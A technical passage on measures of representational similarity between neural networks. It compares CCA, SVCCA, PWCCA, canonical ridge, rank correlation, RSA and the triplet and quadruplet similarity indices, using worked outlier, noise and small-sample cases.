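The value $\rho_1$ is the first canonical correlation. The next pair of sums gives $\rho_2$, and each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same representation. If the narrower representation has $p$ units, there are $p$ canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.

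The calculation starts by whitening each representation, which means rescaling it along its principal directions until the variance is the same in all of them. For $X$ this gives

$$Q_X=X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1/2},\qquad Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_X=I.$$

All singular values of $Q_X$ are 1, so the examples are spread equally in every direction. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that cosine similarity after whitening corresponds to an angle under the Mahalanobis metric, which measures distances relative to the spread of the data.

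After whitening, any weighted sum $Xw$ can be written as $Q_Xa$, and its length is simply the length of $a$. The problem becomes to maximise $a^{\mathsf T}Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Yb$ over vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1. The answer is the largest singular value of $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$, and the remaining singular values are the other canonical correlations. Researchers usually report their mean,

$$\bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\rVert_*}{p}.$$

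If both representations have $p$ units, this is exactly the Procrustes similarity of the whitened matrices. Some researchers average the squared correlations instead, a score that Klabunde and colleagues also list under the name Yanai's generalized coefficient of determination. Kornblith and colleagues write the squared version in terms of principal directions:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2.$$

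Linear CKA sums the same overlaps but weights each by $\sigma_i^2\tau_j^2$, a factor that CCA doesn't include. Multiplying one unit's activations by a thousand changes the singular values of $X$ but not the space its columns span, so the canonical correlations stay the same.

Batch normalisation shows this invariance in real networks. A batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales each channel separately, and Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code repository for SVCCA and PWCCA, describes such layers as representationally identical to the layer before. But scale can also carry information. In transformers trained for translation, Kornblith and colleagues found that feature scale differed between attention and feed-forward sublayers. The differences were consistent across networks, and CKA detected them but CCA could not.

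### The same score for an outlier and for noise

In the shared-unit case, the outlier unit gives one canonical correlation of 1, and the hundred unrelated directions give correlations of 0. Mean CCA is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01, which is the right value if the outlier unit is meaningless. Procrustes similarity is 0.50 and linear CKA is 0.990.

In the noise case, the ten shared directions have correlations of 1 and the 990 weak ones have correlations of 0, so mean CCA is 10/1,000, which is also 0.01. The two representations share 99% of their variance, so this score is misleadingly low if the weak directions are noise. Equal weighting therefore exposes the misleading similarity in the shared-unit case but makes CCA far too low in the noise case.

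Trained networks often resemble the noise case. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) kept only the 25 directions in a 512-unit layer of an image classifier that matched best between two training runs, and accuracy stayed nearly the same even without retraining. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared a layer at many points during training with the same layer at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled early remained stable, while the 100 least settled continued to drift. They concluded that the drifting directions probably represent noise.

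### SVCCA

SVCCA removes weak directions before applying CCA. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Compute the singular values of each centred representation. For $X$, keep the smallest number $m_X$ of top principal directions that together hold at least 99% of the variance, and choose $m_Y$ in the same way for $Y$.
2. Apply CCA to the two reduced representations.
3. Average the resulting canonical correlations:

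$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{\min(m_X,m_Y)}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(m_X,m_Y)}\rho_i.$$

Raghu and colleagues explain the first step, truncation, with a 50-dimensional layer A and two 200-dimensional layers, B and C. Both B and C contain all of A's directions, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA between A and either layer gives fifty correlations of 1, so it does not distinguish B from C. Truncation reduces B to about 50 directions and leaves C with many more, but the averaged score remains 1 for both pairs because the average is taken over the smaller layer's directions.

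SVCCA gives the desired answer in both cases. In the noise case, the ten strong directions hold 1,000 of the total variance of 1,009.9, or 99.02%, so SVCCA drops all the others and scores 1.0. In the shared-unit case, the weak directions together hold half the variance and the cut-off removes only two of them, so SVCCA scores 1/99, still about 0.01.

However, the noise case only narrowly passes the cut-off. With 1,020 weak directions instead of 990, the ten strong ones would hold 98.99% of the variance, so SVCCA would also have to keep ten noise directions, and the score would drop from 1.0 to 0.5.

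The score also depends on how the cut-off is defined. The main text of *SVCCA* refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix takes 99% of the sum of the unsquared singular values. With the appendix formula, SVCCA keeps 981 directions in the noise case and the score is 0.01. Papers that report SVCCA "at 99%" may therefore be using quite different measures.

An outlier can also change which other directions SVCCA compares, even though it has no extra weight in the average. If the outlier direction holds 90% of the variance, SVCCA needs only another 9% to reach its 99% threshold. It then discards a tenth of the variance outside the outlier instead of a hundredth.

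Changing the threshold may not solve the problem. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on small convolutional networks trained from different random initializations. They could not match corresponding layers with any of them, whereas linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time.

### PWCCA

PWCCA keeps all the directions but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one, so it needs no cut-off. Morcos and colleagues wanted to give more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the original activations. Let $h_i$ be the activations of $X$ along its $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and let $x_j$ be the activations of its $j$-th unit. The score is

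$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert.$$

The weights come only from $X$, so swapping the two representations can change the result. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this by adding the scores for the two orders.

To test PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial representations with 200 units and 2,000 examples. Each pair shared between 20 and 199 signal directions, and the rest was weaker, independent noise. As the number of signal directions fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure. PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA was in between.

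If each canonical direction lies along a single unit, $\alpha_i$ equals the singular value $\sigma_i$. PWCCA then fits into a simple series with the other measures. When two representations have the same singular values, and each direction is either fully shared or unrelated, all four scores have the form

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{shared}}\sigma_i^{\,k}}{\sum_{\text{all}}\sigma_i^{\,k}}.$$

| Measure | Exponent $k$ | Shared-unit case | Noise case |
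|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0 | 1/101 = 0.01 | 10/1,000 = 0.01 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 10/110 = 0.09 | 100/199 = 0.50 |
| Procrustes similarity | 2 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 1,000/1,009.9 = 0.990 |
| Linear CKA | 4 | 10,000/10,100 = 0.990 | 0.999999 |

A larger exponent makes a measure less sensitive to weak noise and more sensitive to an outlier unit. No single exponent gives both a score near 0 in the shared-unit case and a score near 1 in the noise case. SVCCA does, because its threshold either counts a direction fully or drops it.

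The deletion experiment by Ding and colleagues gives the same order. Deleting about 55% of the principal components changed PWCCA more than a new random seed does, compared with about 85% for Procrustes distance and 97% for CKA. PWCCA crossed this threshold first even though a new seed changes it enough to outweigh big differences in layer depth.

The PWCCA values in the table depend on how the canonical directions line up with the units, because the sum of absolute values in $\alpha_i$ is larger for a direction spread over many units than for one along a single unit. In the shared-unit case, the hundred weak directions have no true match, so chance correlations determine how CCA combines them, and each canonical direction usually mixes all hundred units. This mixing multiplies these directions' weights by about 8, while the outlier unit's weight stays at 10, so PWCCA falls from 0.09 to about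 0.01. A random rotation that also spreads the outlier over all the units brings the score back to about 0.09. PWCCA is therefore not invariant to rotation, unlike the other measures in the table.

Squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence. Kornblith and colleagues proved that the result is the $R^2$ of a linear regression, the fraction of the variance in $X$ that a linear map from $Y$ can explain. It scores 0.50 in the shared-unit case and 0.990 in the noise case, the same as Procrustes similarity.

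### One moved example

Mean CCA is far more robust to a single extreme example than CKA or Procrustes similarity. Suppose $X$ has $p$ units and many more examples than units, and $Y$ is a copy in which one example has moved by a vector $c$. Any weighted sum of units with weights $w$ at right angles to $c$ is unaffected by the move, so $Xw=Yw$. There are $p-1$ independent choices of such weights, and each gives a canonical correlation of 1. The remaining correlation cannot be negative, so

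$$\bar\rho\ge\frac{p-1}{p}$$

for any distance. With 25 units, mean CCA stays at or above 0.96, while linear CKA can fall to about 0.0005.

The same argument applies when a group of examples all move in the same direction. When Davari and colleagues moved one cube of points away from another in 1,000 dimensions, CKA dropped below 0.2, but mean CCA would have stayed at or above 0.999. If $k$ examples move in $k$ different directions, the lower bound on mean CCA falls to $(p-k)/p$. For a layer with 100 units and 10,000 examples, the bound reaches zero once 1% of the examples have moved independently.

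SVCCA loses this protection because its cut-off depends on variance. With 25 units of equal variance and 10,000 examples, moving one example in $Y$ to 700 times the typical distance from the centre makes SVCCA drop half of the ordinary directions in $Y$. The directions it keeps still match, and the score is about 0.93. At about 1,000 times the typical distance, the moved example accounts for 99% of the variance in $Y$, so SVCCA keeps only the direction that separates this example from the others. No direction in $X$ correlates with it by more than about $\sqrt{p/n}$, so the score falls to about 0.05. If 100 examples move together, this drop occurs at about 100 times the typical distance.

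The PWCCA score depends on which representation supplies the weights. If they come from the original $X$, the 25 directions have roughly equal weight, and the score is about 0.96. If they come from $Y$, the weight of the one mismatched direction grows with the distance of the move, and the score falls to 0.2 or less for an extreme move. Adding the scores from the two orders would hide this difference.

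| Measure | Moved-example case (25 units) |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | at least 0.96 |
| SVCCA at 99% of variance | about 0.05 |
| PWCCA, weights from the original | about 0.96 |
| PWCCA, weights from the copy with the moved example | 0.2 or less |

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* that most similarity measures are not robust to outliers. Mean CCA, however, is robust to a single extreme example if there are enough examples overall.

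### Too few examples

CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, so by a theorem of Kornblith and colleagues, its score is uninformative once a layer has at least as many units as there are examples. Their proof constructs an invertible linear map from one representation to the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with $n$ rows, $p\ge n$ columns and rank $n$. Adding suitable rows below $X$ and $Y$ gives invertible square matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible and satisfies $XA=Y$, so comparing $Y$ with $X$ gives the same score as comparing $X$ with itself.

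With enough units, CCA gives even unrelated representations a perfect score of 1. The columns of a centred matrix lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of examples. When the columns of both matrices span that space, every direction in one has an exact match in the other. PWCCA has the same problem, since any weighted average of ones is 1. SVCCA avoids it only if it keeps far fewer directions than there are examples.

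Mean CCA can be high for unrelated layers even when each layer has well under one unit per example. Suppose two layers have 768 units each and a researcher uses 1,000 examples. After centering, each layer's activations span a 768-dimensional subspace of a 999-dimensional space, so the two subspaces must share at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions. At least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, and mean CCA is at least 537/768 ≈ 0.70.

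This problem especially affects convolutional networks because their layers can have tens of thousands of units. Kornblith and colleagues note that some layers have more units than the training set has examples, and they find it unnatural for a similarity measure to need more data than training the network did.

With more examples than units, chance matches no longer produce perfect correlations, but they still raise the score. notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of a tutorial from the SVCCA repository, recommends about 5 to 10 times as many examples as units. Two Gaussian noise representations of equal width still have a mean CCA of about 0.39 at 5 times and 0.27 at 10 times. The tutorial measured 0.19 for noise with 500 units and 10,000 examples. The mean of the squared correlations would be only 0.05 in that case, because squaring shrinks small values.

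These chance matches also affect the test cases. With 10,000 examples, mean CCA is about 0.28 in the noise case and 0.27 for unrelated representations of the same size. Although the representations in the noise case share 99% of their variance, a researcher who saw only the 0.28 might report moderate similarity, and one who also computed the baseline would find almost none.

The tutorial therefore recommends comparing every score with a random baseline. It does so for the 500-unit second hidden layers of two networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 10,000 test images.

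| Measure | Two trained networks | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 largest canonical correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

SVCCA separates the trained networks from the baseline most clearly, mainly because 20 directions produce far fewer chance matches than 500. The mean of the 20 largest correlations is 0.96, but choosing the best matches also raises the baseline to 0.41. The tutorial calls SVCCA and PWCCA heuristics and warns that low-variance directions may carry real signal in some networks, such as those with saturating activation functions.

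Bartlett's test is another way to separate real correlations from chance. It estimates how many canonical correlations are statistically significant, so a researcher can average only those. Morcos and colleagues describe the test but did not pursue it because its iterative calculation takes a lot of computation.

### Numerical instability and regularisation

Whitening divides each direction by its singular value, which also magnifies errors in weak directions. In the noise case, the strong directions have singular value 10 and the weak ones 0.1, so whitening magnifies an error along a weak direction 100 times more than the same error along a strong one. A direction with singular value 0 cannot be whitened, and such directions are common in practice, for example when a unit is inactive on every input or two units are exact copies. Kornblith and colleagues note that CCA is sensitive to small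 perturbations when the largest singular value is much larger than the smallest.

Several remedies are in use. The tutorial's code removes units with very small activations and adds a tiny constant, $10^{-10}$ in the MNIST example, to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it. Morcos and colleagues also re-orthogonalise the canonical directions before calculating the PWCCA weights, because small errors accumulate. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* reduces every layer to 100 dimensions and then whitens it fully, partly to make layers of different shapes and types easier to compare. Using more examples reduces chance correlations but cannot fix the equal weighting, so the noise case would still score 0.01 with unlimited data.

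A larger constant does more than stabilise the calculation. Adding $\kappa$ to the variance along each direction gives a method called canonical ridge. In the squared form of CCA, a direction with variance $\lambda$ then gets the weight

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa}.$$

The weight is close to 1 for variances well above $\kappa$ and close to 0 for variances well below it, so canonical ridge acts like SVCCA with a gradual cut-off. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, the score equals the mean squared canonical correlation at $\kappa=0$ and approaches linear CKA as $\kappa$ grows.

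| $\kappa$ | Shared-unit case | Noise case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.999996 |

At $\kappa=1$ the measure gives a low score in the shared-unit case and a high one in the noise case, while none of the fixed exponents could do both. Because no direction's weight can exceed 1, a moved example cannot dominate the score. This protection disappears if a researcher sets $\kappa$ as a fraction of the total variance, because the moved example then raises $\kappa$, which lowers the weights of all the ordinary directions.

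$\kappa$ is hard to choose. The value 1 works here because the noise has variance 0.01 and the weakest meaningful directions have variance 1, but a researcher wouldn't know these variances for a real network. Kornblith and colleagues consider choosing $\kappa$ by cross-validation, but object that this takes a lot of computation and that the resulting estimate would depend on the sample size. They also argue that regularisation makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous, and judge canonical ridge less useful for exploratory work.

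## Measures based on ranks

Replacing activations with their ranks limits the influence of large values without a penalty or cut-off to tune. Among 768 activations, the largest gets rank 768 whether its value is 3 or 3,000.

Which outliers ranking protects against depends on which numbers the researcher ranks. Ranking activations across the units within each example, or across the examples within each unit, limits the influence of an outlier unit. Ranking the distances between examples limits the influence of an outlier example, but an outlier unit can still dominate the score.

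### Ranking the units within an example

The simplest use of ranks is to replace cosine similarity with a rank correlation. Let $r_i$ be the rank of unit $i$ among the $d$ activations in one vector, and $s_i$ its rank in the other. If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho_S=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{d}(r_i-s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the units' ranks in one vector and their ranks in the other. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of units that both vectors put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1.

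In the earlier example, two vectors of 768 coordinates share a value of 50 in one coordinate. If the other coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, there are no ties and the cosine is about 0.77. The coordinate with the shared value has the top rank in both vectors, which adds only about 0.004 (3/768) to Spearman's correlation and 0.003 (2/768) to Kendall's. Five such coordinates would add about 0.02 to Spearman's correlation, less than its typical chance variation of 0.04.

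Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, tested this replacement on word vectors, treating each 300-unit vector as a sample of 300 observations. Cosine similarity equals Pearson correlation when the average over the units is zero, and for three common sets of word vectors this average was nearly always close to zero. Pearson correlation summarises a relationship well when the data are jointly normal, but a single outlier can hide it. They therefore proposed testing the vectors for normality and using rank correlation if most fail.

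The normality test predicted fairly well where ranks would help. The table gives results on the 2016 edition of a benchmark in which people rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. Each sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, and the scores are correlations with the human ratings.

| Word vectors | Sentence vectors that pass the normality test | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
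| GloVe | 0% | 0.514 | 0.621 |
| fastText | 0% | 0.643 | 0.730 |
| word2vec | 96% | 0.647 | 0.646 |

Most individual fastText word vectors pass the test, but the vectors of many very common words don't. Since almost every sentence contains some of these words, the averages fail.

On comparisons of single words, ranks gave a significant improvement for GloVe on three of nine datasets and no significant difference on the other six. For fastText and word2vec, ranks never helped significantly and did significantly worse on two datasets each. Ranks can hurt even when outliers are present. On one set of sentence pairs, Spearman's correlation lowered the GloVe score from 0.43 to 0.36, so the large values that ranks suppress evidently sometimes carry meaning.

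A milder remedy is to clip extreme values before computing the cosine. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) lists clipping alongside Spearman's correlation and max-pooling, which combines word vectors by taking the largest value in each unit instead of the average.

Rank correlation across units is not invariant to rotation. In the 768-coordinate example, a rotation can spread the shared value of 50 over all the units, adding 1.8 to half of them and subtracting 1.8 from the rest. The cosine stays at 0.77, but Spearman's correlation rises from about 0 to about 0.73. Rank correlation therefore protects against an outlier unit but not against a dominant direction spread over many units.

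Spearman's correlation can compare examples within a network but, like cosine similarity, can't directly compare vectors from two separately trained networks. To compare two networks, a researcher can compute the correlation between every pair of examples within each network, then correlate the two resulting matrices. *Predictive coding with spiking neurons and feedforward gist signaling* uses Spearman's correlation to compare the pairs of examples.

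In the shared-unit case, if the activations are Gaussian and each direction lies along a single unit, the two matrices correlate at about 0.96 when examples are compared by cosine similarity, but at only about 0.07 when they are compared by Spearman's correlation. Randomly rotating both representations raises the Spearman result above 0.9 as well.

### Ranking the examples within a unit

A researcher can also rank each column of the activation table, replacing a unit's activations on $n$ examples with the numbers 1 to $n$. The researcher can then centre the ranked tables and compare them with any other measure.

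Ranking limits both kinds of outlier. Every unit without ties has the same variance after ranking, so an outlier unit has no more weight than the rest. An extreme example can at most have the highest or lowest rank in every unit, which puts it $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times the typical distance from the centre. In the moved-example case, linear CKA on the ranked tables stays above 0.999, however far the example moves.

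Like CCA, ranking has the disadvantage that giving units equal variance also amplifies noise. If each direction lies along its own unit, linear CKA after ranking is about 0.01 in both the shared-unit case and the noise case, apart from chance overlap. Rotation again removes the protection against outliers. When the shared outlier direction is spread evenly over all 101 units, the units already have equal variance, and CKA after ranking is still about 0.99.

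Ties are also a problem in networks whose units are often exactly zero. If a unit is zero on 99% of the examples, those examples share one average rank. The ranked unit then has only $1-0.99^3$, or about 3%, of the variance of a unit without ties. Ranking therefore almost removes a unit that responds strongly to only a few inputs, even if the network depends on it.

Standardising, a related step, subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which preserves the relative distances between values. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* does this before comparing networks with brain scans. Standardising equalises the units' variances, but a single example can still have an extreme value. With 10,000 examples, one can lie about 100 standard deviations from the mean, leaving the others close to zero.

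### Ranking the distances between examples

Ranks are most common in representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced to neuroscience in *Representational Similarity Analysis*. They wanted to compare computational models with brain recordings, but there was no obvious way to match a model's units to recorded neurons or points in a brain scan. RSA avoids the problem by comparing distances between examples:

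1. For each representation, compute the distance between every pair of examples. With $n$ examples this gives $n(n-1)/2$ distances.
2. List the distances from both representations in the same order of pairs.
3. Correlate the two lists.

The distance is often Euclidean, or 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. RSA with ranks converts these distances to ranks only in the third step, after every unit has contributed to them.

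Neuroscientists adopted rank-based measures mainly because of how they record brain activity. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that a brain scan may reflect neural activity nonlinearly, so even a correct model might predict only the order of the distances, not their sizes. *The topology of representational geometry* describes Spearman's correlation as the common choice in neuroimaging, and *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* gives the same reason for using it. Researchers also use Spearman's correlation to compare networks with human similarity judgements.

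Nili and colleagues recommend a version of Kendall's coefficient, $\tau_A$, when some of the models predict ties. A model that only separates animate from inanimate objects, for example, predicts many equal distances. Spearman's correlation and other versions of Kendall's coefficient tend to favour such a simplified model over the true one, and $\tau_A$ is less likely to do so. However, $\tau_A$ takes much longer to compute, and they consider Spearman's correlation a good alternative when no model predicts ties.

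### Why an outlier unit still dominates

In the shared-unit case, ranking the distances comes too late to reduce the outlier unit's influence. Suppose the activations are Gaussian. A direction with variance $\lambda$ then adds an amount to the squared distances that varies across pairs of examples with variance $8\lambda^2$. For the shared unit, $\lambda=100$, so this is 80,000. For the hundred unrelated directions, $\lambda=1$, so together they contribute 800. The squared distances in the two representations therefore correlate at

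$$\frac{80{,}000}{80{,}000+800}=0.990,$$

the same as linear CKA, which also weights a direction by the square of its variance.

Ranking these distances lowers the correlation only to about 0.92. If the shared unit separates one pair of examples noticeably more than another, that pair is further apart in both representations. The unrelated directions change the order only when the shared unit contributes almost equally to the two pairs' distances.

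One extreme example has little effect on Spearman's correlation between pairwise distances. With 10,000 examples, it is involved in only 9,999 of roughly 50 million distances. Moving it very far away puts those distances at the top of the ranking but barely affects the order of the rest, so the correlation stays above 0.999. Pearson correlation on the squared distances would fall to around 0 if the example started at a typical distance from the centre.

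### Triplet and Quadruplet Similarity Indices

Soares and colleagues use the order of distances to build scores that are easier to interpret. Their Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) and Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) measure how often two distances have the same order in both representations.

TSI takes three different examples and asks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. Let $d_X(i,j)$ be the distance between examples $i$ and $j$ in $X$, and let the sign function return −1, 0 or 1. Then

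$$\mathrm{TSI}=\Pr_{i,j,k}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(d_X(i,j)-d_X(i,k)\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(d_Y(i,j)-d_Y(i,k)\big)\Big],$$

where the probability is over all choices of three different examples. QSI compares two pairs with no example in common:

$$\mathrm{QSI}=\Pr_{i,j,k,l}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(d_X(i,j)-d_X(k,l)\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(d_Y(i,j)-d_Y(k,l)\big)\Big].$$

A TSI of 0.8 means that 80% of the triplets have the same order in both representations. With Euclidean distance, neither index changes under rotation, uniform rescaling or a shift of all the points. 1 − TSI and 1 − QSI are the shares of comparisons whose order differs between two representations, and both are metrics because such shares satisfy the triangle inequality.

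QSI is almost the same as RSA with Kendall's $\tau$. With $N$ examples and no ties, Soares and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\tau+1}{2}=\frac{4}{N+1}\,\mathrm{TSI}+\frac{N-3}{N+1}\,\mathrm{QSI}.$$

The left-hand side is Kendall's $\tau$ over all the distances, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 examples, QSI has 99.6% of the weight on the right-hand side. TSI uses only the comparisons between distances that share an example, which make up the other 0.4%.

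Four points on a line illustrate the difference between the indices. They start at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, where $D$ is very large, so they form two distant pairs with gaps of 1 and 2. The last point then moves to $D+1$, which makes both gaps 1. No point's ordering of the other three changes, so TSI is 1. QSI has three comparisons to make:

| Comparison | Before | After | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
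| First gap with second gap | 1 < 2 | 1 = 1 | No |
| First to third point with second to fourth | $D<D+1$ | $D=D$ | No |
| First to fourth point with second to third | $D+2>D-1$ | $D+1>D-1$ | Yes |

QSI is therefore 1/3. Unlike TSI, it detects that the second pair has become tighter relative to the first. But QSI also responds only when an order changes. If the second gap had shrunk from 2 to 1.1, all three comparisons would have kept their order and QSI would have been 1.

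### The baseline of 0.5

For two independent representations, TSI and QSI both have an expected value of 0.5 if there are no ties. Exchanging $j$ and $k$ reverses a triplet comparison, and both arrangements are equally likely when the examples are random draws. Each representation is therefore equally likely to give either order, and two independent ones agree half the time. If ties occur with probability $p_X$ in one representation and $p_Y$ in the other, the expected value is

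$$p_Xp_Y+\tfrac12(1-p_X)(1-p_Y).$$

The baseline for TSI and QSI doesn't depend on the number of units or examples. Soares and colleagues checked this with independent points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional cube, varying the number of points with 500 units and the number of units with 1,000 points. TSI and QSI stayed near 0.5 throughout. CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA scores covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and in some settings were nearly perfect even though the data were unrelated.

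The comparison is somewhat unfair to CKA, because Soares and colleagues appear to have used its standard estimator instead of the debiased one. Mutual kNN overlap, the proportion of nearest neighbours that two representations share, looked stable in their test, as did CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to these shared neighbours. Both used ten neighbours, and their scores started to depend on sample size at 400 points or fewer.

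TSI and QSI can both fall below 0.5, and for four points on a line both can reach 0. For six points on a line, an exhaustive computer search found minimums of 0.17 for TSI and 0.11 for QSI. Soares and colleagues conjecture that the minimum approaches 0.5 as the number of points grows, but they haven't proved it.

### A guarantee against outlier examples

Only comparisons that include an outlier example can change when it moves. Suppose $m$ of the $N$ examples are ordinary and the rest are outliers. The shares of triplets and quadruplets that contain only ordinary examples are

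$$c_{\mathrm{TSI}}=\frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{N(N-1)(N-2)},\qquad c_{\mathrm{QSI}}=\frac{m(m-1)(m-2)(m-3)}{N(N-1)(N-2)(N-3)}.$$

If $S$ is the score on the ordinary examples alone, the score on all examples lies between $cS$ and $cS+(1-c)$, however extreme the outliers are.

With 20 outliers among 1,000 examples, $c_{\mathrm{TSI}}$ is $(980\times979\times978)/(1000\times999\times998)=0.941$, and the corresponding value for QSI is 0.922. These values are lower bounds on TSI and QSI if the ordinary examples match perfectly. With 10% outliers, the bounds fall to about 0.73 and 0.66.

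The guarantee is less reassuring for scores near the baseline. If the ordinary examples have a TSI of 0.57, outliers making up 2% of the examples could move the score anywhere between 0.54 and 0.60. This range of 0.06 is almost as large as the distance between 0.57 and the baseline.

The guarantee offers no protection against an outlier unit, because the unit affects every example and so leaves no comparison unaffected. The three test cases confirm this difference. The table assumes Gaussian activations and leaves out chance overlap. In the second row, each direction lies along a different unit.

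| Measure | Shared-unit case | Moved-example case | Noise case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.990 | about 0.0005 | 0.999999 |
| Linear CKA after ranking examples within units | 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.01 |
| RSA with Spearman's correlation | 0.92 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| TSI | 0.89 | at least 0.9997 | above 0.999 |
| QSI | 0.89 | at least 0.9996 | above 0.999 |

In the shared-unit case, one unit alone makes 89% of the comparisons agree. For a shared unit with 9% of the variance and 1,000 unrelated directions, TSI is about 0.77, compared with 0.91 for CKA.

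TSI and QSI also depend on the distribution of the outlier's activations. They fall to about 0.75 if the shared unit takes only the values −10 and 10, equally often. The unit then determines the order in the half of the comparisons where one pair of examples has equal values on it and the other has opposite values. In the other half, the unrelated directions determine the order, and the representations agree only by chance. Linear CKA is 0.990 for either distribution.

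Soares and colleagues describe a similar situation with two very distant clusters. Shuffling the points inside one cluster leaves CKA close to 1, because the gap between the clusters dominates the score. TSI and QSI, however, drop below 1.

### The outlier experiment

Soares and colleagues also tested the measures by moving 2% of the examples in a copy of a representation and comparing the copy with the original. They used two datasets:

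- 1,000 artificial points drawn uniformly from a 50-dimensional cube.
- The activations of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 10,000 validation images from CIFAR-10.

Each selected example moved in its own random direction, by up to many times the average distance between examples. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Measure | Result as the outliers moved further away |
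|---|---|
| CKA | Fell to nearly 0 |
| CKNNA | Fell to nearly 0 |
| Mutual kNN overlap | Fell to nearly 0 |
| SVCCA | Declined noticeably, but less than CKA |
| PWCCA | Declined noticeably, but less than CKA |
| TSI | Stayed close to its lower bound of about 0.94 |
| QSI | Stayed close to its lower bound of about 0.92 |

The results were similar on both datasets. The two neighbour-based measures collapsed because they used dot products to find neighbours, which lets one extreme example enter many other examples' neighbour lists.

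The experiment tests outlier examples but not outlier units, so it doesn't support a general claim that TSI and QSI resist outliers. It also omits relevant competitors, including RSA with Spearman's correlation and plain mean CCA, which also resists a few extreme examples. Based on the arithmetic of ranks, RSA with Spearman's correlation would have scored about 0.92 with the same 2% of outliers. Its score for unrelated data is 0, compared with 0.5 for TSI and QSI, so it would have lost less than either relative to the baseline.

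### Use on trained networks

Soares and colleagues also followed the same kind of vision transformer through training and compared it at each stage with its final state. TSI and QSI started near 0.5 and rose steadily to 1. When they compared it instead with the final state of a network trained from a different random start, both indices also rose but stayed below 1. CKA followed a broadly similar pattern, so this test mainly shows that the ordinal indices work on ordinary networks.

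Soares and colleagues tested the measures on three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, by comparing its vectors for 50,000 images with its vectors for their text labels. The larger models classify images more accurately (63.3%, 68.1% and 75.4%), so the two sets of vectors should match better as model size increases. TSI and QSI rose with each increase in size, but CKA fell from the medium to the large model.

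They attribute CKA's fall to the increase in units per vector, from 512 in the two smaller models to 768 in the largest. But the CKA estimator they used in this experiment corrects for sampling bias, which should remove much of this effect. The cause could be something else, such as a few high-variance directions in the largest model. Three models are also too few to establish which measure follows accuracy better.

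### Computing cost and sampling error

Checking every triplet would take on the order of $N^3$ operations, and every quadruplet $N^4$. Soares and colleagues reduce both to about $N^2\log N$ by sorting the distances, which is also how fast algorithms for Kendall's $\tau$ work. TSI can process one example's distances at a time, so it needs memory proportional to $N$, while QSI has to store all the distances and needs memory proportional to $N^2$.

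Random sampling is much cheaper. To estimate either index to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to check

$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

random triplets or quadruplets, whatever the size of the dataset. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability takes 18,445 comparisons. In their training and CLIP experiments, Soares and colleagues used 10 million, which reduces the error to about 0.0004.

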